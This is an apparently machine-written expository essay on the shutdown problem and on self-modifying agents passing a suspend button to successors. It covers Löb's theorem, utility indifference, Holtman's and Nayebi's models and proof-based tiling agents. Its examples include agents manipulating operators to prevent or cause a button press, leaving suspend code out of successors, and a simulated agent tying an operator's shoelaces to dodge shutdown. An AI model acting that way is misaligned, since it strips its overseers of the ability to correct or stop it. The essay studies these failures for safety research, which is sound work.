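# Passing a suspend button on to self-built successors: proof, self-trust and Löb's theorem

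## The suspend button, successors and Löb's theorem

A self-modifying agent is a computer program that can rewrite its own code or build other programs to act in its place. Such agents matter to AI safety research because a safeguard in the first program does little good if its replacements lack it. Some of this research studies agents that approve a replacement only after proving, in a formal system of logic, that it is safe. Löb's theorem, published by the logician Martin Löb in 1955, is an obstacle for these agents because it restricts what a formal system can prove about the reliability of its own proofs. An agent needs a proof of that kind to approve a replacement that reasons as it does.

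Suppose that such an agent runs a water-treatment plant, and that the operators have a button that suspends it. The agent has drafted a new version of itself with better planning code. The new version would take over tonight and draft further versions over the following months. Before handing over the plant, the agent must judge whether the new version, and everything it goes on to build, will obey the button. All of these programs are successors, where a successor is any agent built by another agent, including a rewritten version of the builder.

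The suspend button comes from the older shutdown problem. In *Shutdown problem* (2016), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), asked for an AI that will "suspend itself safely to disk" when someone presses a button, and that neither objects to the button nor tries to keep people from pressing it. He added that suspension should leave no hidden copy carrying on with the old goal. A successor could also carry on with that goal. An agent that rates outcomes only by its current task will by default delete the code behind the button, according to *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* site. The aim there is an agent that will instead "install the same button on whatever new servitor robots it creates". *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* (2024) makes the requirement recursive, so that it also covers the successors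 that those successors build.

### The property to pass on

To prove anything about the button, the agent needs an exact statement of what obeying it means. Divide time into steps 0, 1, 2 and so on. Let B(t) stand for "someone presses the button at step t", and H(t) for "at step t the agent and all its descendants are suspended". For a fixed number of steps k, the suspend-by-deadline property is

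S_k: for every t, if B(t) then H(t+k).

The number k allows time for saving work and closing valves. Without a deadline, the promise becomes the suspend-eventually property:

for every t there is an m ≥ 1 such that, if B(t), then H(t+m).

Any agent with S_k for some k ≥ 1 also has the suspend-eventually property, but the converse is false. For example, an agent that responds to a press at step t by suspending at step 2t always suspends eventually. For any k, however, it misses the deadline if the press comes after step k.

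S_k is narrow. It allows the agent to resume at step t+k+1 unless someone has pressed the button again. It also holds trivially if the agent has locked the operators out of the control room, since nobody then presses the button. Keeping the agent from manipulating the button is a separate problem, and an agent that never manipulates its button could still build successors without one.

S_k is a test case made for the comparisons that follow. It does not appear in the literature on self-modifying agents, which usually considers broader examples. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) mentions the condition "up to time ℓ, the AI does not destroy the world", and most of the paper concerns an agent's whole expected utility, a number that rates everything the agent might bring about. With a button that has a deadline, we can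 ask whether one small property is easier to pass on than these broader ones.

### Why the deadline matters to a logician

The two versions of the promise differ in logical form, and much of what follows depends on this difference. A world is computable if a program can work out each of its steps from the steps before. In a computable world, anyone can check the condition "if B(t) then H(t+k)" for a particular t by running the program up to step t+k. S_k therefore has the form "for every n, a mechanically checkable condition holds", which logicians call Π1. If S_k is false, some finite run will expose the failure, but no finite run can show that S_k is true, because there is always a later press to try.

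This works even if no program can compute when the operators will press the button. The condition can then range over every finite record of presses, and the statement is still Π1 because whole numbers can encode such records.

Without a deadline, the agent only has to suspend eventually after someone presses the button. If the button is pressed at step 100 and the agent is still running a million steps later, this doesn't refute the property, because the agent may still suspend. A counterexample would have to be an endless run. The property has the form "for every n there is an m such that a mechanically checkable condition holds", which logicians call Π2.

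A familiar parallel in arithmetic is "for every n there is a prime larger than n", which is written as a Π2 statement. Euclid's proof also shows that one of these primes is no larger than n! + 1 (n! is the product of the numbers from 1 to n). With this bound written in, anyone can check each case by a finite search, so the statement becomes Π1. The deadline k makes the statement about suspension Π1 in the same way.

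### Approving a successor without predicting it

If the new version is the better planner, the agent at the water plant can't establish S_k by working out everything the new version will do. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of mathematics and AI alignment, gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. Anyone who could foresee each of its moves could play at least as well by making those moves. People can still be confident that Deep Blue will win, even when they are less sure of its next move.

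A reader of the entry objected that a person with enough paper could work through Deep Blue's computations by hand and so predict every move. That is true, so the principle depends on limited time. But an agent that had to run its successor's entire future in advance would gain nothing by building it.

The Vingean principle requires that an agent be able to trust a successor without predicting its particular actions. In a proof, the successor's observations and actions may appear only under words such as "every", as in "for every action the new version takes, S_k still holds afterwards". MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announces a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, calls this kind of reasoning about one's own future versions "Vingean reflection".

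Such a proof has to start from the successor's design. Suppose the design requires the successor to prove that an action preserves S_k before taking it. The old agent can confirm this by reading the code, so it learns that the successor will have a proof for every action it takes. It still has to infer "this action preserves S_k" from "the successor has proved that this action preserves S_k".

Engineers would normally only test the new version. In the announcement of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), Yudkowsky argues for more than testing because a risk that recurs independently at every rewrite accumulates. If each rewrite has a one in a thousand chance of losing the button, the probability of losing it within a thousand rewrites is about 63 percent. A proof carries no such risk at each rewrite. It is as reliable as its axioms, and a computer chip is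 predictable enough for proofs about code to apply.

The same announcement concedes that the formal model is very far from how a realistic AI would work. It again defends the model by analogy with chess, arguing that someone who cannot describe perfect play even with infinite computing power is confused about the game and will not build a good player with limited power. A critic in the discussion below asked why this model should be more relevant than any of perhaps 10^10 equally likely others. Fallenstein and Soares replied to a similar doubt in their own paper. They granted that logic is a poor tool for the physical world but considered it a natural one for source code, and they expected many of the difficulties to have analogues in frameworks without formal proofs. The chess argument does establish that if an agent with unlimited computing power cannot justify trust in its successor, faster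 hardware alone will not help. But it gives no estimate of how often real systems will meet the problem, so the critic's question remains unanswered.

### Theories, provability and trust

A formal theory is a set of axioms with rules of inference that generate theorems from them (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*). The two theories that matter most here are Peano arithmetic (PA) and ZFC. PA has axioms for zero, adding one, addition and multiplication, plus the principle of induction, by which every number has a property if 0 has it and n+1 has it whenever n does. ZFC is the standard theory of sets, in which mathematicians can do nearly all their ordinary work.

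PA is only about numbers, but numbers can code other things. Kurt Gödel assigned a number to every formula and every proof, and a similar coding covers the run of a computer program. In a computable world, B(t) and H(t) therefore become formulas of arithmetic, and S_k becomes a statement that PA might prove. The same coding lets PA handle facts about proofs, since checking whether a number p codes a correct proof of a formula φ is mechanical. The formula □φ, read "φ is provable", abbreviates "there is a number p that codes a proof of φ". A subscript shows which theory the proof is in, as in □_T φ.

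A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction. Con(T) is the arithmetical statement that T is consistent: for every number p, p does not code a proof in T of 0 = 1. Like S_k, this is a Π1 statement. A theory is sound if all its theorems are true. Every sound theory is consistent, but a consistent theory can have false theorems, as in the button example below.

Trust in a theory T takes the form of a reflection schema, the family of all statements

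□_T φ → φ,

one for each formula φ. In words: if T proves φ, then φ. People who rely on T assume this without remark. Fallenstein and Soares did so when they argued that their agent, which departs from a default action only when it has proved the alternative at least as good, never does worse than the default. The argument works "as long as we believe that the theorems of T are actually true". For the agent to repeat the argument about its successor, its own theory has to prove the corresponding statements about the successor's theory T′. Their version of the schema therefore has a variable in it: for every n, if T′ proves φ(n), then φ(n). The variable is there to satisfy the Vingean principle, since n can stand for whichever action the successor turns out to choose.

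### The theorem and its proof

In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked about sentences that are equivalent to their own provability. If PA proves B ↔ □B, what follows about B? Löb's answer, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* recounts, came out of a more general result:

If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

Here □ means provability in T, where T may be PA or any of the usual stronger theories. Henkin's sentence B is provable because T proves B ↔ □B, which includes □B → B. Löb's theorem severely limits self-trust, since T proves "if φ is provable, then φ" only when it already proves φ.

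The proof needs three facts about provability, now known as the Löb conditions, which hold for all formulas A and B:

- D1: if T proves A, then T proves □A.
- D2: T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- D3: T proves □A → □□A.

D1 holds because T can verify any particular proof that exists. D2 holds because joining a proof of A → B to a proof of A gives a proof of B. D3 is D1 proved inside T. The proof also uses Gödel's diagonal lemma. For any property that arithmetic can express, the lemma gives a sentence that T proves equivalent to "this sentence has the property".

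Arbital's *Proof of Löb's theorem* prepares the reader with a joke. Let S be the sentence "if S is provable, then I am Santa Claus". Suppose S is provable. Then so is "I am Santa Claus", by combining S with the fact that S is provable. If provable statements are true, I am Santa Claus. So from the supposition that S is provable, it follows that I am Santa Claus, and that is exactly the content of S. We have just proved S, hence S is provable, hence I am Santa Claus. The formal proof follows the same route, with φ in place of Santa Claus and L in place of S. Assume that T proves □φ → φ. Then T proves each of these lines:

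1. L ↔ (□L → φ), for a suitable sentence L, by the diagonal lemma.
2. □(L → (□L → φ)), by D1 from the left-to-right half of line 1.
3. □L → □(□L → φ), by D2 from line 2.
4. □(□L → φ) → (□□L → □φ), by D2.
5. □L → (□□L → □φ), from lines 3 and 4.
6. □L → □□L, by D3.
7. □L → □φ, from lines 5 and 6.
8. □L → φ, from line 7 and the assumption □φ → φ.
9. L, from line 8 and the right-to-left half of line 1.
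10. □L, by D1 from line 9.
11. φ, from lines 8 and 10.

The proof uses the assumption only at line 8, to go from "φ is provable" to "φ". Lines 1 to 7 hold for every φ, including "Santa Claus exists", so only the step at line 8 causes the problem.

T cannot in general infer φ from □φ, because □φ only states that some number codes a proof of φ, without producing the number. As Arbital points out, the axioms of arithmetic also fit structures that contain "nonstandard" numbers beyond all the ordinary ones. In such a structure, the number that codes the "proof" may be nonstandard, and then it does not correspond to any finite proof.

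At the water plant, let φ be the statement "action a preserves S_k". A theory that proved □φ → φ for every action a would, by Löb's theorem, prove that every action preserves S_k, including deleting the button's code. So an agent whose theory is sound cannot have this general trust in a successor that uses the same theory. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this difficulty the Löbian obstacle in their 2013 paper. They also introduced the word "tiling" for agents that approve building highly similar agents, which approve similar agents in turn, in a repeating pattern. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) applies the word to properties and says that a property tiles if agents maintain it over time. In that usage, the question about the water plant is whether S_k tiles.

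### Consistency is enough for a deadline

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, from 1931, follows from Löb's theorem in one step. If φ is the contradiction 0 = 1, then □φ → φ amounts to "0 = 1 is not provable", which is Con(T). By Löb's theorem, if T proves Con(T), then T proves 0 = 1. A consistent theory of this kind therefore cannot prove its own consistency. Con(T) can be added to T as an axiom, but the result is a stronger theory, which cannot prove its own consistency either.

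If T includes PA and is consistent, then any S_k that T proves is true. Suppose T proves S_k for some successor, but S_k is false. Then someone presses the button at some step t, and something is still running at step t+k. A finite computation shows this, and PA can prove the outcome of any finite computation. So T also proves a counterexample to S_k, which makes T inconsistent. The same reasoning shows that if T is consistent, all its Π1 theorems are true, even if some of its other theorems are false. PA can reproduce this argument, so an agent whose theory includes PA and proves Con(T) can infer S_k from "T proves S_k".

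The suspend-eventually property has no such protection. Adding the false axiom that PA is inconsistent to PA gives a theory that, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, is consistent if PA is. A device could respond to a press of the button by checking the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, one per step, and suspending as soon as it finds one that codes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA. The enlarged theory proves that such a number exists, and hence that the device eventually suspends after every press, but in fact the device searches forever. An agent that relied on this theory would never be misled by a proof that a successor suspends by a deadline, because the theory's Π1 theorems are true, but it could approve a successor that never suspends if it required only a proof of eventual suspension.

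## The 2015 shutdown button and the successors it fails to reach

An agent can fail to pass on its suspend button for two reasons. It may be unable to verify that a successor will obey the button, which is the problem the Löbian obstacle raises. Or its utility function, the rule by which it scores outcomes, may not rank an obedient successor above a disobedient one. Even an agent with perfect knowledge of its successors would drop the button if its utility function gave the button no weight.

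Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues studied this question about what an agent wants in *Corrigibility* (2015). They call an agent corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it. Their small formal example is a shutdown button, which they did not expect anyone to fit to a real machine.

### Three steps and five requirements

Their model has three time steps. The agent takes a first action a1. The operators then press the button or leave it alone, and the agent makes an observation o that shows which happened. Finally, the agent takes a second action a2. It knows how likely each observation is after each a1, and it picks both actions to maximize the expected value of a utility function U(a1, o, a2). At the water plant, a1 could be writing the control software for some new pumps, and a2 could be shutting down or carrying on.

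The operators start with two utility functions. U_N describes the agent's normal work. It is a first attempt and may contain mistakes, which is why they want a button at all. U_S rewards shutting down. It can depend on a1 as well as a2, since switching off the original computer achieves little if software written at the first step keeps running. The task is to combine U_N and U_S into a single U that meets five requirements, which the paper calls desiderata:

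1. If someone presses the button, U gives the agent an incentive to shut down.
2. U gives it no incentive to prevent the press.
3. U gives it no incentive to press the button itself or cause others to press it.
4. U gives it an incentive to build sub-agents and successors "only insofar as those agents also obey shutdown commands".
5. Otherwise, the agent maximizes U_N.

### A utility that switches with the button

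The obvious way to combine the two is to let U equal U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, restates this proposal and calls the combined function V.

An agent that maximizes V will build successors that also follow V, because a successor that kept pursuing U_N after a button press would score low by V. It will apply the same test to changes in its own code. An agent that maximized U_N alone would delete its suspend function, but according to Arbital's *Utility indifference*, we should even expect an agent that maximizes V to write one if its code lacked it.

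V fails requirements 2 and 3. Suppose normal operation is worth 10, a clean shutdown is worth 4, and the operators will press the button with probability 0.5. The agent then expects 7. If talking the operators out of pressing the button lowers U_N by 1 and cuts the probability of a press to 0.1, the agent expects 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 4 = 8.5, so it talks them out of it. If a clean shutdown is worth 20 instead, the agent expects 15 by leaving the operators alone and 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 20 = 18.9 by giving up 1 unit of U_N to raise the probability of a press to 0.9. Soares and colleagues prove both results for any manipulation that lowers U_N by a fixed amount. They add that an agent unable to reach its own button might deliberately cause harm so that the operators press it.

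Setting the value of a shutdown at exactly 10 removes both motives in this example, but according to the supplement, the balance lasts only a moment. If a pump fails and the value of normal operation drops to 6, the agent gains by getting the button pressed. The difficulty extends beyond this formula. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves three theorems which suggest that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to cause or prevent the button press, even when they must give up something they value to do so.

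### Utility indifference

Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's four authors, had proposed that the agent should do the balancing itself and keep it up to date. The technique is called utility indifference. Write v_N(a1) for the expected value of U_N after a1 if nobody presses the button, and v_S(a1) for the expected value of U_S after a1 if somebody does. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse,

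U = U_N(a1, o, a2) if nobody presses the button,

U = U_S(a1, o, a2) + f(a1) if somebody does,

where the correction term is f(a1) = v_N(a1) − v_S(a1).

The first part of f adds the utility the agent would have expected without a press, and the second part subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. Because f does not depend on a2, it does not affect the agent's behaviour after a press. The agent then maximises U_S, which satisfies requirement 1.

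For any choice of a1, the expected value of U without a press is v_N(a1). With a press, it is v_S(a1) + f(a1) = v_S(a1) + v_N(a1) − v_S(a1), which is also v_N(a1). The expected value of U is therefore the same however likely the press is, so the agent will not give up any expected utility just to change that likelihood.

The same calculation ruins requirement 4. Let a be an action that leaves the agent less able to shut down, and b an alternative that preserves this ability. Suppose that

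v_N(a) − v_N(b) = ε > 0 and v_S(b) − v_S(a) = δ > 0.

Theorem 6 of the paper states that the agent prefers a to b, however small ε is and however large δ is. The proof is that the expected value of U is v_N(a) for a and v_N(b) for b, so it is higher for a by ε, and this difference does not depend on δ.

Suppose the agent at the water plant can write the pump software with suspend code (action b) or without it (action a). Leaving the code out saves a little programming time, worth 0.01. Suppose also that U_S deducts 1,000,000 if anything the agent built is still running k steps after a button press, which is exactly a breach of the suspend-by-deadline property S_k.

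| | b: with suspend code | a: without suspend code |
|---|---|---|
| v_N, expected U_N if nobody presses | 100 | 100.01 |
| v_S, expected U_S if somebody presses | 0 | −1,000,000 |
| Correction term f | 100 | 1,000,100.01 |
| Expected U if somebody presses | 100 | 100.01 |

The correction term cancels the whole penalty, so the agent leaves the suspend code out. It would be indifferent if including the code didn't lower its utility, but it won't give up 0.01 utility to include it. Even a penalty of a billion wouldn't change this, because the correction term would cancel that too.

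An agent with the switching utility V would choose differently on the same figures. If q is the probability of a press, it includes the suspend code whenever q × 1,000,000 exceeds (1 − q) × 0.01, which holds for any q above about one in a hundred million. The agent's incentive to include the code in its successors is therefore proportional to the chance of a press, but V also gives it a reason to manipulate that chance. If it first made certain that nobody could ever press the button, it too would leave out the code to save programming time.

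Indifference doesn't fully deliver requirements 2 and 3 either. Before the observation, the agent behaves like one that maximizes U_N and believes that nobody will press the button. Soares and colleagues give the example of a coin toss worth 10 for heads and 0 for tails. An agent that only watches the toss expects 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the coin has landed heads in every case without a press, so the agent expects 10 and builds the arm. They think a different treatment of hypothetical cases might fix this fault. They consider the neglect of successors harder to fix, because the refund is central to how indifference works.

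### How much should a button cost?

Requirements 4 and 5 are in tension. A true maximizer of U_N takes the extra 0.01, however this affects the agent's ability to shut down. If requirement 5 means that the agent must act exactly like such a maximizer until someone presses the button, then it can't give up utility to include suspend code, and requirement 4 fails. Soares and colleagues illustrate this with a construction project where the agent writes the software for heavy machinery. The agent won't spend the time and computing power needed to make the machines stop on command.

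The agent needs some exchange rate between U_N and passing on the button, and neither the requirements nor the correction term supplies one. The word "otherwise" in requirement 5 suggests that successors come first and U_N second, but "Corrigibility" also rejects passing on the button at all costs. An agent under that instruction could use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it would shut down if asked.

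*Corrigibility* also does not favour simply penalizing the agent for building successors without buttons. The agent would still have its original reason to build them, plus a new reason to look for designs that the penalty fails to cover. The paper compares this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. It considers a program that searches for ways around its operators dangerous even if everyone expects the search to fail. Later proposals have not always met this standard.

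### What counts as suspended

All of this assumes that U_S rewards the right thing. Yudkowsky treats finding a U_S that really means "suspend safely" as a separate half of the shutdown problem, which must be solved before asking how to make an agent switch to U_S.

To suspend a program that runs on one computer and has barely affected the outside world, it may be enough to save its state to disk and cut the power. It is much less clear how an agent should suspend itself halfway through constructing a building. If its cranes stop immediately, they may endanger people nearby. If it has to take down what it has built, parts of the agent must stay active for hours or days. Telling it to make dangerous materials safe before it shuts down gives it an open-ended task, with the usual risk that it satisfies the wording in a way nobody intended.

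H(t), the part of S_k that describes suspension, has the same problem. For S_k to be a Π1 statement, H(t) has to be mechanically checkable, so someone must decide in advance which machines count as descendants and what state each should be in. At the water plant, a pump controller that freezes with its valves open might satisfy a carelessly written H(t) and flood the plant. A proof of S_k would not rule this out, because it guarantees only what H(t) describes. The deadline k also has to be long enough for the slowest safe stop.

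In a harder example from Holtman's *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), an agent starts and subsidizes a hobby club whose members build petrol engines for its cars. The agent will probably stop the subsidy after a button press, but it is unclear whether it should also disband the club or stop the members from starting another with their own money. Holtman suggests using property rights to limit "stop" to the parts of the world that the agent owns. This boundary can be checked, but it leaves out any descendant that the agent has sold or given away.

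### A simulated agent that keeps its promise and ties shoelaces

A toy simulation discussed under the Alignment Forum post *Corrigibility* shows how an agent can preserve its response to the button and still defeat the button's purpose. The agent chooses by simulating where each action leads. It assumes that the shutdown signal will come whatever the agent does, and it assigns a very large negative value to ignoring the signal. One action, "turn evil", brings a higher immediate reward than the ordinary action of making a point. But when the agent simulates what follows, it finds that its modified self would ignore the signal, so it rejects the modification.

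A commenter objected that this is a good model of goal stability but not yet of corrigibility, because the programmers had named the bad outcome in advance. The commenter wanted an agent that would also reject unforeseen ways of manipulating people. Lumi, a programmer, tested this point with a second version, which has a yard, a lounge, a control room and a forbidden room. The agent earns 3 points for each point-making action in the forbidden room and 1 point for each one elsewhere, and it loses 1,000 points if it fails to react to the signal. When the agent enters the forbidden room, the operator walks from the lounge to the control room to send the signal. The agent goes to the lounge first, ties the operator's shoelaces together, and then earns points in the forbidden room for the rest of the run.

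The agent would have obeyed the signal, and so would any successor it approved. S_k has the same gap, since it holds trivially while nobody presses the button. The simulation is still a useful contrast with utility indifference. Lumi's agent guards its response because it acts as if the signal is certain to come, whereas an indifferent agent acts as if the press will never come and so won't give anything up to keep its response. Lumi's agent can still gain from delay, however. It also predicts its future self by simulating it in full, which the Vingean principle rules out for a successor that plans better than its builder.

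### Holtman's agent protects itself but not all its sub-agents

Holtman's paper states that its agents satisfy all five requirements. For requirement 4, it gives a proof about one kind of successor, simulations of a second, and an assumption about a third.

The example is an agent that runs a car factory. It earns 2 for each petrol car made before the button is pressed and −2 for each one made afterwards, and 1 for each electric car at any time. Its reward function is part of the simulated world, so the agent can rewrite it. The agent judges the results of a rewrite by its current reward function. When the button is pressed, the agent receives a correction like that of Soares and colleagues, equal to the value an agent with the normal rewards would collect from that point on, minus what an agent with the shutdown rewards would collect.

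The first kind of successor is the agent itself with altered shutdown rewards. After a button press, this successor acts on the altered rewards and collects less reward as measured by the original ones. The correction still subtracts what an unaltered agent would have collected, so it does not make up for the loss. Holtman uses this to prove that if there is any chance of a press, the agent strictly prefers an action that leaves its shutdown rewards alone to an otherwise identical action that materially changes them. The proof assumes that the altered agent would also be corrigible. The wider proof of corrigibility also assumes that the agent always chooses actions that leave its reward function unchanged.

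Neither action in the theorem requires a greater sacrifice than the other, so the theorem does not establish how much the agent would give up to keep its correction term. Holtman's simulations give some idea. In one, a cat offers the agent free petrol cars if it will delete the term. The agent turns down 4 cars and accepts 6. With an added penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function, it turns down 5,004 and accepts 5,006. Holtman warns against setting the penalty too high, because the agent might then devote resources to protecting its reward function from giant meteorites, or give in to anyone who made a barely credible threat to alter it.

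The second kind is a separate sub-agent that runs another petrol-car assembly line. The agent can build it with or without a stop function at equal cost. A line that nobody can stop reduces what any agent with the shutdown rewards could collect, so the correction term again rises to match the loss, and the agent is indifferent between the two designs. Holtman therefore adds a penalty of 10,000, applied before the button is pressed, for any state in which an agent with the shutdown rewards would do too badly. In the simulation, the agent then builds the line that can stop.

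That penalty fails for the third kind, a sub-agent that makes only petrol engines. The shutdown rewards count finished cars, so engines made after the button is pressed don't reduce the agent's reward. Gaps like this made Soares and colleagues distrust penalties. Holtman discusses several remedies, then assumes that a different incentive will be enough. On this view, an advanced agent is unsure which sub-goals it will have later, so it should prefer sub-agents that it can stop and redirect. This is plausible, but the parent agent controls the stop function, and after a press its shutdown rewards give it no reason to stop the engine line.

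### Nayebi's agents inherit by definition

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the single balance between U_N and U_S with five utility functions. They reward deferring to the human, keeping the off-switch usable, telling the truth, having little irreversible impact and doing the task. The safety terms are weighted heavily enough to dominate the task term. An agent can "spawn" others, and the definition of corrigibility requires "corrigible progeny". Every spawned sub-agent, and every sub-agent it spawns in turn, must shut down on request and leave the switch alone in all future rounds.

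The main theorem for many rounds limits the probability that the agent ever acts without approval, lies or takes an irreversible step, given limited errors in its learned utilities and its planning. For this theorem, Nayebi defines the spawn action so that each new agent receives its parent's values, so the result does not show that the agent would choose to build corrigible successors. One suggested part of the low-impact term penalizes changes to the agent's own values, but the proofs do not depend on it. The full proof, in the extended version of *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), replaces the agent's bad moves one round at a time and adds up the effects, with no separate step for spawned agents. It also needs the safety weights to outweigh everything that could happen in later rounds. Adjusting the weights can achieve this only if each round counts for less than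 a third of the one before. Otherwise, the designer has to clip the rewards. At one third, a reward ten rounds away counts for about one sixty-thousandth of a reward now, which is a poor fit for an agent that plans months of rewrites.

Nayebi separately considers the case where an attacker overwrites the inherited values. No algorithm can decide, for every agent and every environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. For any program P, the proof builds an agent that idles unless P halts, in which case it takes one forbidden action. An algorithm that could always classify such agents would solve the halting problem: it could decide whether any given program eventually stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. But Nayebi shows that an efficient randomized check is possible over a fixed number of steps. For S_k, a check of the first H steps covers only presses up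 to step H − k.

The impossibility result applies to a checker that must give a verdict on any program. An agent that designs its own successor has an easier task, because it can skip the programs it cannot judge and build only those it can prove safe.

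## The agent that acts only on proofs of safety

In their 2013 paper, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff modelled an agent that builds only successors it can prove safe. The agent has a goal G, a set of possible actions and a formal theory T in which it looks for proofs. It takes an action b only after proving in T that b leads to G, and it does nothing if it finds no such proof. Building another agent counts as an action, so the same rule applies.

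S_k can replace G. The agent at the water plant may then change a pump setting or install a new version of itself only after proving that S_k will hold afterwards.

### The suggester and the verifier

Fallenstein and Soares divide a similar agent into parts. A program called the suggester receives the current observation o and returns either an error or an action a, together with a proof in T that

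EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, f(o)).

Here EU is expected utility and f(o) is the fallback action, which the designers fix in advance. A second program, the verifier, checks the proof. The agent takes action a if the proof is valid and the fallback action otherwise.

Checking a proof is mechanical, so nobody has to trust the suggester, which could be a huge program that no one understands. A bad suggestion would waste only the time needed to reject it. Fallenstein and Soares borrow a phrase from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who hoped for an AI that is "probably beneficial and almost certainly not destructive". The fallback action, which can be as simple as doing nothing, keeps the agent from being destructive, and the suggester is there to make it beneficial.

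In their model, each action includes what the agent's code will be afterward, so keeping the code unchanged is also a choice of successor.

At the water plant, the fallback could be a fixed program that holds the pumps at their current settings, obeys the button and builds nothing. The suggester could be the planning software, and the verifier would require a proof about S_k instead of the original's proof about expected utility.

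### Trying to approve a successor

Suppose the suggester offers an action b that installs the new version. The old version uses the theory T, and the new version has the same design and uses a theory T′. Let C(a) stand for "after action a, every press at a step t leads to the suspension of the agent and all its descendants at step t+k". C(a) covers every possible record of presses, so it isn't true merely because nobody presses the button.

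The old version needs a proof of C(b) in T. The natural argument has six lines:

1. If the new version's next action satisfies C, then so does b, because the new version's code also handles any press that comes before it acts.
2. The new version's fallback action satisfies C.
3. The new version will take either its fallback action or an action a for which T′ proves C(a), because its verifier lets nothing else through.
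4. For every action a, if T′ proves C(a), then C(a) is true.
5. The new version's next action satisfies C, by lines 2, 3 and 4.
6. Action b satisfies C, by lines 1 and 5.

The old version can establish lines 1 to 3 by reading the new version's code. That isn't enough to establish line 4, which requires that whatever the new version proves about C is true.

If both versions use the same theory, so T′ = T, then line 4 requires T to prove □_T C(a) → C(a) for every action a. By Löb's theorem, T then proves C(a) for every a, including an action that deletes all the suspend code and leaves the pumps running. But T also proves ¬C(a) for that action, since a finite computation shows the pumps still running k steps after a press. So if T is consistent, it cannot prove line 4.

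The original argument about expected utility has the same structure. Line 1 becomes an equation that averages over what the successor might observe next, and line 2 becomes the assumption that the new fallback does at least as well as the old one. If T′ = T, then T would prove, by Löb's theorem, that every action is at least as good as the new fallback. As Fallenstein and Soares remark, the fallback would then be the worst of all possible policies.

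Programmers could try to add line 4 to T as an axiom about T itself. The diagonal lemma lets them construct such a theory, but the theory is inconsistent and therefore proves every statement. A verifier that used it would accept a valid proof for any suggestion, including one to remove the suspend code.

The simple form of S_k does not help here. Line 4 needs only Con(T′) for a Π1 statement such as C(a), while a proof about expected utility in general needs more of the reflection schema. But if T′ = T, the old version cannot prove even Con(T′).

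This doesn't make the agent dangerous, because it takes its fallback action and the plant keeps its button. But it rejects the new version even if the only change is a faster sorting routine, and it cannot even use this argument to approve leaving its own code as it is. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* attributes the difficulty to setting up the formalism in the most straightforward way, which leaves open whether another setup could avoid it.

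### What the old version cannot verify

The old version can verify the new version's suspend routine directly. The routine may be a short loop that reads the button at every step and, after a press, saves the current work, closes the valves and stops the processor. The old version can follow each path through this code and confirm that the longest one finishes within k steps. It can also prove that the new version's verifier accepts only valid proofs. Facts like these would be enough to prove C(b) without line 4 if the new version could never alter its code or build anything, so the trouble comes from those abilities and not from the suspend routine.

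But S_k also covers descendants. Three months from now, the new version may install forty pump controllers and a replacement for itself. Whether these all suspend on time depends on which designs the new version approves, and it will approve them based on proofs that do not exist yet. The old version knows that every approved design will come with a valid proof of compliance, but it cannot prove that a design with such a proof will comply.

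Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, makes the same distinction. Accepting one particular judgement by a second agent is easier than giving it general permission to act, which requires the first agent to affirm every judgement the second might ever make. One solution is to forbid the second agent to act and use it only as an assistant that proves theorems. The new version at the water plant would then send each design back with its proof, and the old version would check the proof itself. The old version would not need line 4, because it would have the actual proof. For a machine that rewrites itself, Weaver suggests that this could mean putting parts of the code off limits. The drawback is that the original verifier has to stay in charge of every later change. Accepting only exact copies of a known program would also avoid line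 4, but it would rule out improvements.

The Löbian obstacle is also different from the fact that no program can judge all others. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) define a gate as a program that always halts and either accepts or rejects a proposed update. They prove that no gate can accept every real improvement and reject every other update. For any given gate, they construct an update that runs the gate on its own code, then acts so that it is good if the gate rejects it and bad if the gate accepts it. At the water plant, such an update would keep the suspend code only if the gate rejected the update.

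An agent that accepts only updates with a valid proof of safety in a sound theory will never accept an unsafe one, but Moser and colleagues show that it must reject infinitely many safe ones. An agent could tolerate rejecting strange programs like these. The Löbian obstacle is more serious because it blocks ordinary successors that work just as their builder does.

### Seven rewrites

The six-line argument works if the successor uses a weaker theory than its builder. Fallenstein and Soares describe the simplest arrangement, which comes from the 2013 paper. T0 is ZFC, and each theory T_{i+1} is T_i plus the reflection schema for T_i, in the version with a variable. An agent that uses T7 can then prove line 4 for a successor that uses T6, which can approve one that uses T5, and so on down to T0, allowing seven rewrites. All these theories are consistent if ZFC remains consistent when we add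 an axiom saying that a strongly inaccessible cardinal, a very large kind of infinite set, exists. Mathematicians usually make the same assumption to prove ZFC consistent.

A stack for S_k can use weaker theories. Since C(a) is Π1, T_{i+1} only needs to add the single axiom Con(T_i) to T_i. But the agent still uses up one theory with each generation, so the narrower property doesn't let a stack of the same length cover more generations.

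When the agent reaches T0, the button still works. The agent refuses any action it has not proved safe, and it can install a fixed controller if it can prove from the code that the controller complies. It has lost only the ability to approve successors that go on making decisions by proof.

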